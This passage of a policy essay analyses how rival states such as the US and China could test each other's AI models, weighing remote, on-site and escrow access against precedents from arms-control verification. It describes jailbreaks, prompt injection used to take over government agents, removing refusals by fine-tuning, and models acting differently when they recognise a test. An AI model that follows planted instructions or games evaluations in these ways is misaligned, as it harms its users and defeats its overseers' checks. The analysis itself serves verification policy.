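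Testing a model takes far less space than checking a country's whole computing industry. By the memory figures above, one server with eight processors can run a model with a trillion weights, so the shared facility could be a single locked room. Both states could post guards there and supply their own cameras and seals. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready, and a room is much easier to inspect than a data centre.

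The states would still need a server that neither of them had tampered with. They could buy twenty on the open market, let each side take several apart, and draw the test machine by lot from the rest. If one state had tampered with a single server, it probably wouldn't be drawn, and if it had tampered with all of them, the other side's engineers would have several chances to notice. The draw wouldn't help against a flaw that the manufacturer had built into every chip and that inspectors couldn't recognise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem.

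## What rival states might concede

State B's choice among these arrangements depends on what it expects to lose. A test can expose the model's weights, its design, which attacks work on it and how the government uses it. State A also takes risks, because every probe reveals something about State A's methods.

### What the tested state could lose

The weights are the most valuable item and are easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one terabyte, fits on a fingernail-sized memory card. A thief could send it abroad in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. State A would then have a working copy without paying to train it, and could remove its refusals by fine-tuning and keep attacking it at home for years after the inspectors left. State B runs little risk of this with a remote interface, but on-site testing and escrow bring State A's code or staff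 close to the weights.

Design secrets contain less data than a model's weights but stay useful for longer, because a good training method also improves the next model, while a stolen model loses much of its value once a better one replaces it. Full token scores can reveal a model's width, and no practical limit on output protects a secret that fits into one sentence. Inspectors on site might also notice how many processors the model needs, which hints at its size.

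Even if a tested party shares only text replies, a rival can train its own model on them, which developers call *distillation*. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling a House committee that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal". A test of 10,000 replies adds little to what a rival could collect from a public service, but if the model is unreleased, those replies might be the first the rival has seen.

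A text-only test that goes as planned can still leave State A with a list of working attacks. How much this matters depends on the attack. A prompt that gets weapons advice out of the model mainly helps criminals and terrorists. A prompt injection could help State A itself by letting it take over an AI agent that reads email or repairs software for State B's government. State B could allow tests of refusals and exclude tests of its agents, but a method State A develops for one might also work on the other.

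State A's intelligence services may want to keep the best attacks secret. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, American agencies already decide whether to tell a software manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for their own use. State B should expect a verifier to weigh the same choice. An escrowed machine could avoid the problem by sending successful attacks to State B alone for repair and giving State A only the count. State B would then have State A's best attacks and could train its model against them.

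Finally, testing could reveal State B's military uses of the model. If State B has trained a model on its military plans, a tester could ask about those plans and learn from the answers. Even a refusal might show which subjects State B considers sensitive. State B could offer a civilian version instead, but State A would then learn little about the military one. State B could also restrict the test to agreed subjects, such as biological and chemical weapons, and have a filter block everything else. State A would have to make sure that the filter didn't also block its attacks.

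### What the verifier could lose

State B can train against State A's probes and learn from its weapons questions, as the chapter on testing at State B's facilities described. Using an attack that works on State B's model could also show State B how to attack State A's own models, since a similar attack may work on them. State A would be wise to try every attack on its own models first and fix what it can.

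The probes also show State B what State A can't do. If State A's engineers spend two weeks on a model without breaking it, State B learns roughly how good they are. A state with strong offensive cyber units may prefer to hide its skill by having capable testers use only published methods. A pass would then mean only that the model withstood the attacks State A was willing to show, so State B couldn't use it to reassure anyone who knew that State A had held back.

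### Reasons to accept a test anyway

The simplest reason to accept testing is reciprocity. State B lets State A test its model and gets to test State A's model in return. If each state fears that the other's model will help terrorists make weapons, both gain information that they couldn't easily get by spying.

Even if both states grant equal access, the one with the better model has more to lose from a leak and less to learn from its rival's design. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reported that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" in May 2026 for the United States to keep its lead. He also said he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were ahead. Scher and Thiergart note that international cooperation might not be necessary if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security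 around its model weights. A government that believes this has little reason to open its models to a rival.

States have accepted unequal terms in arms control before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In a deal on AI testing, one state could, for example, grant deeper access to its models in return for looser chip controls from the other. But a leading AI state risks more by opening its model than the Soviet Union did by destroying its extra missiles, because the other side might copy the model.

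A state might also accept a test because refusing would look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal itself a violation. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect two sites. The agency's board declared the country in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, although no inspector had seen what was inside.

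How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an honest state would refuse. Let *q* be State A's estimate, before it asks, of the chance that State B is cheating. If a cheat refuses with probability *v* and an honest state with probability *h*, then

*P*(cheating | refusal) = *qv* / [*qv* + (1 − *q*)*h*].

Suppose *q* is 30% and State A demands full weight access. A cheat might refuse 90% of the time and an honest state with secrets to protect might refuse 60% of the time, so a refusal would raise State A's estimate only to 39%. If State A instead asks for a narrow test that an honest state would refuse only 10% of the time, and a cheat still refuses 90% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate to 79%. A cheat would probably refuse a narrow test less often, since it is easier to pass, but even if it refused only 40% of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate to 63%. State A can therefore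 learn more from a refusal when it asks for less access.

State A could draw the wrong conclusion from a refusal. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors during the 1990s, and the American and British governments treated its evasions as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. A State B that has kept its promises might also refuse because it expects to fail, since strong attackers break most models. A refusal would be better evidence of cheating if the agreement set a realistic pass mark, such as withstanding a certain number of queries.

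State B may also want others to believe in its restraint. Safeguards cost money and can make a model less useful, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a state that holds back alone may be at a disadvantage. It gives the example of a system that would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction if its developer didn't secure it. One state's caution does little to reduce that risk while another state is careless. If a test convinced State A that State B was being careful, State A might be more willing to pay for its own safeguards. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, similarly expect that states will agree more readily to rules when they can check compliance.

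A model test is only indirect evidence of restraint, though, because State B may show that one model refuses dangerous requests while holding another version that doesn't. A test can also reveal that State B's model is weaker than its rivals thought. A state that relies on its reputation to deter rivals may not want to prove that it lacks a dangerous ability, even if the proof would reassure them.

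What a state will concede can change quickly. Wasil and colleagues say that its willingness to accept intrusive inspection may depend on how much it distrusts the other side and how worried it is about AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated relatively quickly on nuclear weapons. A serious AI accident might similarly make inspection acceptable, but it might also increase distrust if each government blamed the other.

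### Managed access to chemical plants

A similar conflict between inspection and secrecy arises under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but a procedure called *managed access* lets it negotiate what the inspectors see.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, an inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's lists and their breakdown products. The inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with such a list, which keeps a company's other chemicals out of the results. If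 the state withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

A model test could borrow much of this. State B could hide the architecture and the model's hidden instructions, and the judge model could report only answers about agreed weapons topics. The duty to offer an alternative would be especially useful. If State B refused to let State A compute gradients, it would have to offer something of similar value, such as more queries or a version of the model with the filters off.

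A clean result is weaker evidence in model testing than in chemical inspection, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test and nobody knows how likely a given attack is to find a flaw. Traces of nerve agent have the same chemistry whoever collects them, and laboratories know how small a trace their instruments can detect. Managed access is also unproven in its hardest case, the challenge inspection. Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

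### Information barriers around warheads

An inspector can measure the radiation from a sealed container to confirm that it holds a nuclear warhead, but detailed measurements can reveal how the warhead is built. Engineers from several countries therefore developed the *information barrier*, a sealed device that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or red light.

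American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a plutonium component from an American weapon. The device checked properties such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. It showed the visitors the results as lights and hid the measurements. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together and practised with ordinary radioactive sources in place of a warhead, since Norway has no nuclear weapons and couldn't lawfully learn how to make them.

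A secure enclave that runs an attack and releases only a result works much like the information barrier that Britain and Norway developed for inspecting nuclear warheads, and it raises the same two worries. The inspector has to trust that the result is genuine, and the owner that nothing else gets out. Britain and Norway dealt with this by using simple parts that both sides could examine. AI chips are much more complex. A single Nvidia Blackwell processor has more than 200 billion transistors, far too many for inspectors to check one by one.

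The limits are also harder to agree on, because no measurement defines a safe model the way isotope proportions define weapons-grade plutonium. The two states would have to choose a pass mark for a green light without knowing how many flaws a slightly stricter mark would catch.

Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object wasn't nuclear, and a reading near the natural background revealed nothing about weapon design. Checking that an AI model lacks knowledge of weapons exposes far more, because it requires fine-tuning the model. Information barriers have not yet been used to confirm a warhead under any disarmament treaty, so they remain unproven in practice.

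### Telemetry from missile tests

During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements by radio, such as its acceleration and how its engines are working. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to encrypt most of this data, known as *telemetry*, and to give each other recordings of it with the information needed to interpret them. The recordings helped each side check how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released, while the nuclear design of the warheads stayed secret.

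This is the closest of the three precedents to score access, because each side gave the other readings from inside the system as well as letting it watch the result. The wording of an agreement also matters. The earlier SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, banned encryption only where it impeded verification, and the two governments then argued for years about which Soviet encryption the ban covered. An agreement that promised "relevant" token scores would invite the same argument.

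Missile telemetry was harder to fake than token scores would be. The state testing the missile needed accurate readings for its own engineers, and the other side could check them by tracking the flight with radar. State B's server would produce scores only because State A had asked for them, and State A would have no independent measurement to check them against. An adaptive attacker also has to choose each new input, whereas the observers of a missile test didn't choose what the missile did.

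The exchange shrank when the two sides' interests diverged. In the talks on New START, which took effect in 2011, Russian officials objected that the Americans would learn more because Russia was developing new missiles and the United States wasn't. The two sides agreed to share recordings of up to five launches a year, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. State B would presumably like that rule, but if it could choose which models to open, State A might see only the harmless ones.

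### Models whose weights are already public

Some developers publish their weights, which removes most of the need to bargain. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run every attack described so far, including fine-tuning, without the developer seeing the probes. State A also knows which model it is testing, because it runs the file itself.

Chinese developers have published many strong models, which has allowed the American testing centre CAISI to test some of them. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models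 to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test. The comparison may also have favoured the American side. A downloaded model lacks the filters that a developer can run around its own service, and CAISI could access some of the American models, such as GPT-5, only through such a service. The gap is so wide that filters may not explain all of it, but the figures don't separate the effect of training from that of other protections.

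The test also shows how a rival government may use the results. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A state that opens a private model to its rival should expect similar publicity if the model does badly, and may want a rule on who can publish what.

None of this reveals much about models that China keeps private. The developer can withhold a stronger model or one built for the military, give the public version more safety training, or stop publishing altogether. State A could develop attacks using the public version as a surrogate, but it would still have to try them on the private model.

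Open weights also make reciprocity less attractive to the United States. American testers can already examine many Chinese models at home, while the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret. If both governments offered weight access, the United States would be exposing secret weights in exchange for access that, for China's published models, it already has.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

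Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about the risks of AI, but neither has publicly offered the other access to its models. The Chinese commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) set out the results of President Xi Jinping's state visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the American and Chinese announcements. Both passages promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round of talks in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither mentions testing.

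The incident channel requires much less of the two governments than a model test would. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. A government can report such an event without showing anyone the model. Triolo still expected the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

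Testing entered the public discussion in November, when Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices. Such an exchange could cover how to write test questions or grade answers, and it would not require either side to give the other access to a model. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump announced the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start.

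The US and Chinese leaders reached one specific understanding, that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but it didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Testing a model would be a poor way to monitor compliance, because the promise concerns how officers use a system, not what the system refuses.

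On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China was threatening countermeasures even as both leaders promised more cooperation on AI. A government that wants to keep its rival's programmers off rented chips will probably hesitate to let them run attack code beside its best models. AsiaOne reported on 21 November that the presidents were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

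The two governments could start by separately testing the same open-weight model and comparing their results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which doesn't include China, ran such an exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024. Neither side would have to expose a secret model, and each could withhold its best attacks. They would learn whether their testers agree on what counts as a violation, which they need to know before one accuses the other.

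### Four packages compared

No two rival states are known to have signed an agreement to test each other's private models. The ranking below is therefore an inference from the experiments and precedents above. It starts with the package that State B would most probably accept.

| Package | Attacks enabled | What State B exposes | What State A exposes | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text-only remote access | Rewritten prompts, trained attacker models, human testers, suffixes from other models | Answers and working attacks | Its probes | State A has to believe that the right model answered |
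| 2. Remote access with restricted scores | The same, plus random search on agreed tokens | Slightly more, if the tokens and queries have a cap | Its probes and the tokens it follows | State A also has to believe the scores |
| 3. On-site runs of State A's code | Gradients, changes to activations and fine-tuning as well | Some design details, and possibly the weights if the code review fails | Its probes and its attack code | State A has to trust State B's machine, and State B has to trust its own review |
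| 4. Escrow in a jointly controlled facility | The same as on site, including code that State A keeps partly hidden | The weights and design, if the protections fail | Little, if the protections hold | Both have to trust the hardware and the guards |

The order reverses when the packages are ranked by the attacks they enable. Escrow ranks first because State A could use its best private methods there, and on-site testing is close behind. Text-only access is the safest package for State B's secrets and escrow is the most dangerous, mainly because a single failure could leak the weights. State A's secrets are safest in escrow and most exposed on site.

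The types of access are harder to rank by the trust they require. Text-only access requires almost no trust from State B, but State A has to take State B's word for which model is answering. Escrow removes much of that problem but requires trust in chips and guards. For the United States and China, the chips would also be a political problem. In the same November story, AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Eight H200s together have about 1.13 terabytes of memory, which is barely enough to run a model with a trillion 8-bit weights and too little to add a large attacker model. A shared facility in China with newer processors would need an exception to American export rules.

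Restricted scores look like the best trade after plain text. State B gives up little if it limits the tokens and the number of queries, and State A may need far fewer probes. But the scores don't make it harder for State B to substitute another model, so State A should use them to search faster, not as better proof of which model it is testing.

On-site testing is worth its drawbacks when State B claims that its model lacks dangerous knowledge, because it allows fine-tuning, which the two remote packages don't. Unlike escrow, it doesn't require either side to wait for new hardware.

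Escrow is the least likely to come soon, because State B would have to risk its most valuable secret on protections that engineers haven't finished building. Arms control also moved slowly towards intrusive inspection. Under the first SALT agreements, in 1972, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other equipment. The two governments didn't agree to station inspectors outside each other's missile plants until fifteen years later. AI models change far faster than missiles did, so a similar delay would leave many generations of models untested.
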